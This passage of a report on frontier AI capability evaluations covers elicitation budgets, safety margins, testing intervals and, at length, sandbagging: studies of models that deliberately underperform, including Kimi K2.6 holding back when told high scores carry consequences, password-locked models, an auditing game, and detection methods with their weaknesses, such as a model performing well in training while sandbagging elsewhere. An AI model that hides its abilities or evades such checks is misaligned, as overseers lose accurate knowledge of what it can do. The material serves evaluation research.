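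Some flat curves reflect a limit in the model. If it lacks a fact and can't look it up, it may fail however long it works. Testers could check that explanation by supplying the fact and seeing whether the model then succeeds. They could also try a different scaffold and a set of independent attempts. If the score stays flat under all of these, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the capability, though other methods might still work.

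### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always try something else, so they need a reason to stop. In its 2024 example protocol for autonomous risks, METR proposed a practical limit of about a month and less than $2 million. It argued that if a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month, other people probably won't make huge gains without a large effort. But METR noted that the team might be unlucky and miss a simple trick, and that progress elsewhere could later make such gains easy.

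METR also recommended giving a model a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones would cost $2,000, so the budget would be at least $4,000 for each attempt. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for an earlier AISI study of the same range. Even tests with 100 million tokens have been cheap by METR's standard. METR didn't recommend spending much more than the human cost because agents at the time rarely made good use of the extra budget, but the newer results weaken that reason.

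#### Matching the attacker

For misuse, a developer can aim to match the elicitation a particular attacker could achieve. AISI's protocol covers the attacker's skill with elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject, and computing budget. A state, unlike a novice, can build its own scaffolds and run many copies of a model at once.

Novices can afford more than a small token budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, solved 76.1% of the challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of $60 for AISI's capture-the-flag tests, in which budgets went up to 50 million tokens. Many criminals could pay that. A developer who tests with a small budget because its threat model concerns novices may be leaving out one of the few advantages that a novice can buy.

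Expertise is harder to buy, but it spreads when people publish their tools. A novice can download a good scaffold and use it without understanding how it works. Testers therefore need to include the best public tools even when they are imitating an unskilled attacker.

#### Standing in for the attacker

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a more demanding approach. A group of testers, called a "bounding adversary", tries to get the model to do the dangerous task. The testers are at least as capable as the attackers the developer is worried about, so if they fail, the attackers should fail too.

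To justify using testers in place of attackers, the developer compares the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are more skilled. They can also read everything the terrorists can read, so when someone publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too.

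The contractors would be a poor substitute for everyone who might work on a model after its weights become public. Suppose each new idea has a 1% chance of producing a large improvement, independently of the others. A team that tries 50 ideas has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works, while a community that tries 1,000 is almost certain to find one. Redwood Research doubts that any developer can build a bounding adversary for the whole machine-learning research community.

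The approach therefore works best when the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then assume that attackers and their tools won't change for a short period, test the model against them, and repeat the test as methods improve. If the model becomes more dangerous, the developer can still restrict access.

The testers' skills also matter, because a hundred contractors who all try similar prompts may find less than a team of five who know the subject and can fine-tune the model. The developer has to show that those skills match the attack, but it may know little about the attackers, particularly if they work for a state.

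#### Adding a margin

A developer can also admit that its elicitation was incomplete and require the model to score well below the threshold. METR's protocol recommends raising the measured score to account for improvements that could happen after the test, then comparing the adjusted score with the threshold.

The growth measure from AISI's study can provide part of this margin. If the score is rising by *g* points per tenfold increase in budget, and an attacker might spend *k* times as much as the testers did, the margin is

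*g* × log₁₀(*k*).

Suppose a model's score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending, the threshold is 50%, and an attacker could spend 20 times as much as the developer spent on the test. The extra spending would add about 13 points, so the model would have to score below 37% on the developer's test. The developer might subtract another 8 points for better prompts and tools, the gain that METR measured with GPT-4, and require a score below 29%.

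Each part of this calculation is uncertain. Growth can speed up beyond the tested budget, as it would if testers gave models too few tokens to finish The Last Ones. The 8 points come from old models and harmless tasks, and if METR's two scores had independent errors, the true gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points. Adding the two parts also assumes that the improvements don't interact, but a better scaffold may help a model most when it has a large budget.

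Using a margin is still better than comparing the raw score with the threshold, because the developer must state how much improvement it expects. Anyone who later raises the score by more than that has shown that the margin was too small.

### Autonomous harm

None of these methods gives an upper limit on what a model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a model acts on its own, testers have no human attacker to match. Something the model encounters in use might also bring out an ability that no tester saw.

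Redwood Research uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for when a developer tries to build a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously in the test as the real one might after release. The developer usually does this by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task or on similar ones. The training method must bring out the model's best performance, and it might fail to do so for several reasons, even if the model isn't deliberately hiding its abilities.

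One reason is that people may not know what the best performance looks like. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Testers who trained a model to copy those experts could make it perform worse by taking away a method that suits it. They could instead let the model experiment and reward whatever works, but some tasks have too many possible strategies to search thoroughly. And if people grade the results, they may fail to recognise a strategy that is better than any they know.

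Good demonstrations are also expensive. If a task takes a specialist a week, a developer may be able to afford only a handful of demonstrations, which might be too few for the model to learn from.

A model may have abilities it wasn't directly trained for. Redwood Research describes a possible future model that learns from experience while it works. If it were trained to do this over days, it might also be able to do it over a month. The developer might have no practical way to train for month-long learning, and so no way to bring out the ability in a test. Similarly, testing one agent at a time wouldn't have measured what hundreds of copies did together in the attack on Hugging Face.

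A developer can check its elicitation by taking a model with a known ability, training it to hide that ability, and seeing whether the testers can recover it. If they succeed with several different models, that is useful evidence that the elicitation works. But the check can only use abilities that someone has already seen in a model, so it can't show that the testers would find a new one.

METR's 2024 protocol for autonomous risks allowed for incomplete elicitation by setting a very low threshold. METR judged that a model with a time horizon below one hour, on an early version of that measure, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if someone scaled it up fourfold. The gap between one-hour tasks and a catastrophe was meant to be large enough to cover any capability the elicitation had missed. On METR's later measure, which is calculated differently, GPT-5.6 Sol's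 time horizon is 11.3 hours even when cheating counts as failure. A developer of such a model can't rely on that gap and would have to defend a much higher threshold.

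## Sandbagging: when a model may hide what it can do

Better prompts, better tools and larger token budgets reveal a model's capabilities only if the model does its best. A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. If it can recognise a test, its score may depend on what it expects the testers to do with the result.

Sandbagging makes repeated testing less reassuring. Suppose one test catches 70% of the dangerous models that do their best. Three such tests miss only 2.7% of them, if the tests fail independently. But if 10% of dangerous models hold back on every test, three tests miss about 12%, and more tests can't bring the figure below 10%. Larger token budgets don't help either, because a model aiming for a low score can get one with any number of tokens.

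A model may sandbag because it has a goal of its own that a high score would threaten. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, write that a developer might cause sandbagging by trying to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method that only hides it. A developer could also train a model to fool outside testers, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions.

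How much a developer should worry depends on whether models can sandbag, whether they do it without being told to, and whether testers can detect or undo it.

### When holding back would pay

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) work out when a rational agent would sandbag. Their agent takes a series of tests and on each one earns a reward equal to its danger score. If its total reward reaches a threshold, the developer withdraws it and it loses everything it has earned. Otherwise the developer releases it, and it can act without supervision for *T*′ further steps, each worth *μ* on average if it takes its most dangerous action.

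Suppose that one action gives the agent the best chance of staying under the threshold. The agent will prefer that action if

β(*h* + *T*′*μ*) ≥ ε,

where *h* is its total so far, β is how much the action improves its chance of release, and ε is the most it could gain during the tests by doing something else.

In the simulations, the most dangerous action scored 78.4 on average. If the agent can expect 100 steps after release, those steps would total 7,840, so raising its chance of release by one percentage point adds about 78 to its expected total score, as much as one more answer at full strength. With a lenient threshold, the best strategy was to perform at full strength for roughly the first 5 to 10 of 50 tests and then mix in weaker actions. With a strict threshold, the agent switched to its weakest action sooner.

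A score that starts high and then drops might therefore be a warning sign. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test for sandbagging that uses only the sequence of scores, and they study its reliability in simulations. An agent that spread its good answers evenly through the tests would presumably be harder to detect.

This mathematical model assumes that the agent knows the threshold and has a reason to want release. It shows what such an agent would do, but it isn't evidence that any existing AI model is like that.

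### What models have done

The evidence that models can sandbag is fairly strong. Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations and lowered their performance to match that of weaker systems.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects sandbagging in Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights. They prompted the model to act as if it had a hidden goal, then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. Some questions came with a note saying that the task stood in for a dangerous capability and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

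Kimi K2.6 sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of those without it. Its written reasoning explains most of the variation among attempts with the note. The model doubted that the note was genuine in about half of these attempts, and sandbagged in only about 6% of those. It accepted the note in another 42%, and sandbagged in about 95% of those.

Haroen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on fictional documents that made the note more believable. The sandbagging rate rose to 96%, and the model still never sandbagged on questions without the note.

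In this experiment, suspecting that the test was artificial usually led the model to answer properly, and it held back when it believed that a high score would have consequences. Making a test more realistic could therefore lower a sandbagging model's score. The finding runs counter to testers' common worry that a model will hold back when it notices a test.

The experiment also suggests that testers could look for sandbagging by making the consequences of a high score more believable and seeing whether the score falls. Haroen and colleagues treat a larger gap between the two scores as evidence of a hidden tendency to sandbag, but they warn that finding no gap doesn't show the tendency is absent. A model might sandbag in both conditions, or the documents might not convince it.

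#### Sandbagging without instructions

Kimi K2.6 was following a prompt, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what models do unprompted. Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that would hide their intentions without such a prompt. They put 13 models with public weights in scenarios where the models faced a threat, such as decommissioning, that they could avoid through misconduct. Suspicion of oversight did not reliably lead any of the models to behave well. Most either refused out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in an evaluation.

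Those scenarios tested misconduct, not dangerous capabilities, and the survey didn't include the leading closed models. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites some contrary evidence from 2024 experiments by Meinke and others, in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being explicitly told to. Unprompted sandbagging is therefore possible, but neither the survey nor these experiments show how often it happens in the tests developers rely on.

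Reading a model's reasoning is currently one of the best ways to learn why it did badly. Haroen and colleagues expect this to become less reliable. They cite several sources, including OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for the claim that written reasoning can become a less faithful record as training methods and model designs change. They also cite work showing that training for greater capability can make models reason more often about tests and possible oversight. A developer may then see more signs of evaluation awareness and find it harder to tell what effect that awareness has.

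### Password-locked models

Researchers often check elicitation methods on a password-locked model, whose ability they already know. The model performs well when its prompt contains a particular password and imitates a weaker model otherwise. Testers try to elicit the ability without the password, and researchers compare the resulting score with the model's score with the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. They then fine-tuned each model on correct answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little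 information.

Training on demonstrations from one subject usually also recovered the model's hidden abilities in other subjects, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject where the model had never hidden its ability did little to recover the others.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often well below its own full ability, however many examples they used. They point out that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

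If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successes. This often worked for programming and code critiques, but worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

One of the methods generated 640 answers per round. If a model gets 1 answer in 20 right, a round yields about 32 successes to learn from. If it gets 1 in 10,000 right, a round has only a 6% chance of yielding any, and all 50 rounds the researchers ran would yield about three. A model that held back consistently enough could leave this kind of training with almost no correct answers to reinforce.

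Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether their models were easy to unlock because the researchers had locked them late in training. In a toy problem with very small models, those locked from the start could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many demonstrations.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation on models that were harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden knowledge, and combining techniques helped. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the harder models. The paper's summary lists anti-refusal training among the successful methods. This is a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

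The results of these experiments depend on how strongly the model was locked as well as on how good the elicitation was. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post about *The Elicitation Game*, a researcher who had worked on other password-locked models said that the locks on the study's ordinary locked models seemed much weaker than his team's. Basic prompting had not improved his team's mathematics model at all. A developer who reports that its methods unlocked a test model therefore needs to show that simpler methods had failed.

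### The auditing game

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Testers of a real model don't know whether it is hiding anything, so they may mistake a weak model for a deceptive one. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI set up a game to see how well testers would do without that knowledge.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, capture-the-flag challenges and tic-tac-toe.

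Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag tasks. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them harmless quirks, such as switching between languages, to arouse suspicion. Oak had quirks too, so the blue team couldn't use quirks to tell which models were sandbagging.

The blue team could compare each model with a smaller one that it knew to be honest. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each honest model. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

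In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team spent 40 person-hours, caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest models. The real game was much harder. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | Behaviour | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
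|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The probabilities the team reported are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

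#### How the blue team went wrong

After the first phase, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. METR advises reading failed attempts to decide which ones reflect a real limit, but a sandbagging model can produce failures that look real.

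Meanwhile, models that were not sandbagging looked as if they were. Yew was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a bigger model to do better, so it treated Yew's ordinary weaknesses as signs of deception. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half.

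Prompting also misled the team, which tried several kinds of prompt, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger's score to jump. But irrelevant prompts raised honest models' scores too, and some of those models improved more than Cedar did.

#### What one demonstration changed

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single correct solution from the task being tested. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tasks, which convinced the team that Cedar had been sandbagging.

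The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on capture-the-flag. They trained Oak on other tasks, and when its capture-the-flag score didn't improve, they wrongly became less suspicious that it was sandbagging. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one capture-the-flag solution, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. So one demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

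But Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training had done more than undo the sandbagging. The size of a rise after training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

Honest models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models scored almost perfectly because the opponent was predictable and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

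Part of these gains may be due to chance, because the blue team tested each model at several points during training and kept the best result. If a model with a true success rate of 50% took ten independent tests of 100 questions each, its best result would be about 58% on average, even if training had no effect. The actual inflation would be smaller because results from successive points in one training run are not independent. Testers could avoid it by choosing the stopping point on one set of questions and scoring the model on another.

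Removing sandbagging was thus easier than detecting it. Removal is also more useful for an inability argument, because a developer can compare the score after training with the threshold without knowing whether the rise came from sandbagging, poor elicitation or something the model learned. Detection still matters, because sandbagging on one test casts doubt on the model's results on all other tests, including those it wasn't trained on.

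The game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice round, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game were also versions of the same Llama model.

### Noise and internal probes

Noise injection requires no demonstrations. Testers make small random changes to a model's weights and repeat the test. The changes usually make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model they may disrupt whatever is holding the score down. Testers can measure the effect with the improvement ratio:

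ξ = best score at any noise level / score without noise.

When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. A score of 40% would rise to about 44% in the first case and 42% in the second. The ratios varied too much between tasks for testers to classify a model from a gap that small. The method had worked much better on models that were only prompted to underperform, with a typical ratio of about 2.

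A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team trained probes to tell whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks, and the team would have done somewhat better in the first phase if it had trusted them.

The probes gave false alarms on Baobab because it often used double negatives, and they didn't work on Oak. The team also needed examples of honest behaviour to judge what counted as a high probe score. If a model is deceptive in those examples too, its activity during the test will look normal by comparison.

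In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish a small sandbagging model from the original model it was based on. The probe separated the two almost perfectly, but it also flagged at least 99% of the examples from two versions that had received harmless training, because it had learned to detect fine-tuning. A probe trained with a harmless version as the comparison worked within one training run but met their standard in only one of five tests on new runs. They also found that a detector that catches a fixed model can fail against someone who adapts to the detector.

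#### Switching off parts of a model

Niyigaba and colleagues used a model's internal activity to recover performance. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They asked four models the same 400 exam questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. For each condition, they drew a network that linked heads whose activity varied together, and divided the heads into groups.

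When the models were sandbagging, heads had fewer links within their own groups. The differences were small but held for all four models and all four ways of forming the groups. Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This raised scores in the sandbagging condition more than switching off the same number of heads at random did, and it lowered accuracy in the honest condition by at most 1.25 percentage points.

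To choose the heads, the researchers needed examples of the same model both sandbagging and answering honestly. Testers who suspect a real model of sandbagging may have no examples they know to be honest. They could tell the model to sandbag and look for the heads involved, but a model that sandbags without being told to might do so differently.

The intervention may also have made the models worse at following the instruction to underperform. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* describes several training methods that removed sandbagging by weakening the model's ability to follow its system prompt in general, without teaching it any aversion to sandbagging. Such a method might have no effect on a model that sandbags without being instructed to.

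### Planted and chosen underperformance

The success of single demonstrations is encouraging, but it comes from models that researchers had trained to hold back. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such a model may follow a simple rule, while a real hidden ability might depend on context in more complicated ways. They also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, so the skill may have been unusually easy to bring back. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that recovering information from a model where this is easy is weak evidence about models where it is harder.

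A model with a goal of its own might also respond strategically to the training. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that performs well whenever it thinks it is in training, so that the training does not change it, and continues to sandbag elsewhere. The developer would get an accurate score if the model also did its best on the final test, so the danger is greatest when the model can tell the training tasks from the test.

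Real sandbagging could be easier to catch in one respect. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to do badly, so they didn't have to work it out. A model that hasn't learned this might need to reason about which questions to fail and how to make its mistakes believable. If it reasons in writing, testers may be able to read that reasoning, as Haroen and colleagues could with Kimi K2.6.

#### When nobody can demonstrate the task

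To train a model on correct answers, testers also need a source for those answers. For a capture-the-flag challenge, they can use a solution from an expert or a stronger model. For an open-ended research problem, or an attack that no human could carry out, they may have no suitable solution.

If testers can't solve a task but can check the answer, reinforcement learning is still an option, provided that the model succeeds often enough.

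If testers can neither produce nor check an answer, they have to train the model on other tasks and hope that the effect carries over. It did for Cedar, which gained 17 points on capture-the-flag after training on a science question, but not for Oak, which was holding back only on capture-the-flag. Developers most need to catch models like Oak, which hide one dangerous ability and perform normally on everything else.

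A developer could argue instead that its model isn't yet able to sandbag convincingly, much as Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming. But this argument also depends on a low score. A model may do badly on a test of strategic deception because it is bad at deception, or because it is good enough at it to fail on purpose without being noticed. The developer's case is stronger if it has tested a series of models that improved in small steps, because a model's first attempts at sandbagging would probably be clumsy. If one model is much more capable than the one before it, the developer may never see those clumsy attempts.

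## How long a negative result stays valid

Even if a model performs as well as it can on a well-chosen test and still scores below the threshold, the result applies only to that model with the tools testers had at the time. It stops being useful when someone gets better performance from the same model, or when the developer trains a more capable one.

### Later tools for the same model

GPT-4 Turbo's gains from the Naptime scaffold showed that a model can become much more capable without retraining. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on other benchmarks have also risen significantly, though less suddenly, as people tried new methods with the same models. A model can also learn from examples in its prompt. One that narrowly fails every part of an attack might succeed once a user shows it how, so narrow failures are poor evidence that it will stay harmless.

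Developers also change models without renaming them, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer relying on a low score needs to record exactly which version received it and test again after an update.

A developer can retest and restrict a model that stays on its own servers. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the original result has to hold against every tool and training method that anyone invents later. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that determined states could steal the leading models' weights.

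### Assumptions about the next model

A developer can usually catch a new capability for misuse by testing the finished model before release. Testing then may be too late to prevent autonomous harm, because a model can do damage during training or while only the company's staff are using it. To learn in advance whether its next model will be dangerous, the developer tests its current model for precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities it expects to appear before the dangerous ones. If it finds none, it assumes it can safely train a somewhat more capable model.

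*Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind this practice. Three are versions of the familiar assumptions about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation, and the other four are about how capabilities develop.

#### Precursors are necessary

A model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write code with a well-hidden back door. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody has established that a particular easier skill comes first. A developer that watches for skill at finding software flaws would get no warning if its next model instead got into companies by impersonating their staff. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers can't at present rigorously justify the assumption that precursor skills appear before dangerous ones.

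#### The gap is wide enough

Even a necessary precursor gives no warning if the dangerous capability appears before the next test. A single improvement might also produce both at once. Suppose the precursor is a ten-step practice attack, the dangerous task has 30 steps, and a new training method raises a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 97%. The developer would see success on the practice attack rise from 11% to 74% and success on the dangerous task rise from 0.1% to 40% in the same model.

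Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on "approximate continuity", the expectation that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They don't assume any limit on progress per month, because AI systems might speed up the research. This supports scheduling tests by growth in inputs more than by the calendar. But performance on a particular dangerous task can still jump while general capabilities improve gradually, as the 30-step example shows.

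#### Developers track every input

Training compute is the easiest input to measure, but better data, architectures and training methods also raise capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could track all of these if developers had to report them honestly.

Tracking compute alone is not enough, because it would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to the use of AI. Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because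 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

#### Forecasts are accurate

A developer also has to predict what capabilities the inputs will produce. It could earn trust with a record of good forecasts, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous model may arrive after too few generations to build such a record. Some experts' recent forecasts have been too low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. AISI was also surprised when models solved its Zero Energy range in 2026.

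### Early warnings and testing intervals

Developers allow for these uncertainties with a safety buffer. They set an alert threshold below the capability threshold, so that a model should trigger the alert while it is still too weak to cause the harm. The buffer must be larger than the progress between tests.

Early company frameworks measured model progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and methods. Suppose a model triggers an alert at one level of effective compute and becomes dangerous at six times that level. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, a model that just misses the alert will be tested again before it becomes dangerous. But if danger actually begins at three times the alert level, the model could become dangerous between tests.

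Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to cover improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for them after every twofold increase. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold threshold but extended the time between tests from three months to six.

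Relying on a negative result for a fixed number of months becomes less safe as progress speeds up. METR estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every seven months, so three months covered less than half a doubling. Under a later estimate of 89 days, three months covered a full doubling.

Google DeepMind has since adopted a more flexible rule. It sets alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next risk assessment, and says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress outpaces the buffer these thresholds provide. This could work better than a fixed interval, but outsiders have no set testing frequency to hold the company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only 10% for evaluation frequency, because the company doesn't say how large the buffer is or what determines how often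 it tests.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published Risk Reports, which set out its case that the risks are acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the section didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A developer whose alert triggers only at full automation could therefore be warned too late, however often it tests.

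### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the developer sets its alert at four hours. The margin is two doublings. A margin of *n* doublings lasts *nT* months if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every *T* months. The developer can't spend all of that time waiting for the next test, because it also needs time to run the test and prepare safeguards. The last column assumes that testing and preparing safeguards take four months in total.

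| Task length doubles every | Two doublings last | Longest safe wait between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 89 days | 5.9 months | 1.9 months |

The seven-month doubling time is METR's original estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on models since late 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same update, put it at about 3.5 months, which would make the margin last seven months. If the doubling time is 89 days rather than four months, the margin is about a quarter shorter, but the safe wait between tests is half as long.

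All these rates describe task length, not danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its figures on more than a hundred software tasks. Nobody knows how much harm a doubling of task length adds. A doubling might add none if the attacker still can't obtain a pathogen, or it might be just enough for a model to finish an attack on a company.

The developer may also not know how much of its margin is left. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 3.7 doublings, nearly twice the margin in the example. The model could have been just past the four-hour alert or at four times the danger threshold. Lee adds that such noise could make steady progress look like acceleration.

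### Testing the forecasts against recent history

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a margin of two doublings would have lasted until about March 2027. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would have shortened the same margin to about the end of August 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. By May, AISI couldn't say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

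The February estimate didn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest results are less certain because AISI had few long tasks and had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, relying on estimates for the rest. Without a tight token limit, the models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. An alert based on these tasks would already have gone off, and the developer could learn little from the tasks about how much further the models had progressed.

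OpenAI's cyber designations offer a cruder check. OpenAI first treated a model it was launching as "High" in cyber capability in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published on 5 February 2026. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the higher "Critical" level. The lower level came first, as the precursor approach requires, and gave nearly seven months' warning (about 1.7 doublings at the four-month rate, or 2.3 at the 89-day rate).

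But those dates show when OpenAI made its decisions, not when its models crossed the thresholds. OpenAI applied the "High" label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have had the ability that the label describes. If a later model was the first to reach that level, the actual warning time was shorter. A developer that tested every six months might have had only one chance to notice the change.

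#### Steady growth in broad indices

Broad capability indices show steadier progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of roughly 16 points a year. thezvi thinks progress is accelerating, but grants that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one step up at Mythos Preview. If that reading is right, past trends are a reasonable basis for setting a margin.

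METR concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This finding included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The public trend can therefore be steady while the best models inside a company improve faster. Released models matter most for misuse by the public, but for autonomous harm a developer also has to consider the models that only its own staff can use.

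Even if a broad index rises steadily, a developer would still need a separate alert for each threat.

#### Slower progress on real work

Progress may be slower on work that is hard to grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its suite in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. If a dangerous project needs the kind of judgement this task required, a margin based on tasks with clear answers may last longer than the table suggests.

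OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If we assume that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles, the length of task that agents complete half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, or one doubling every five months. The length they complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, or one doubling every 19 months. Both doubling times are rough, and the 80% estimate is especially uncertain because it extrapolates to much shorter tasks than those in the data.

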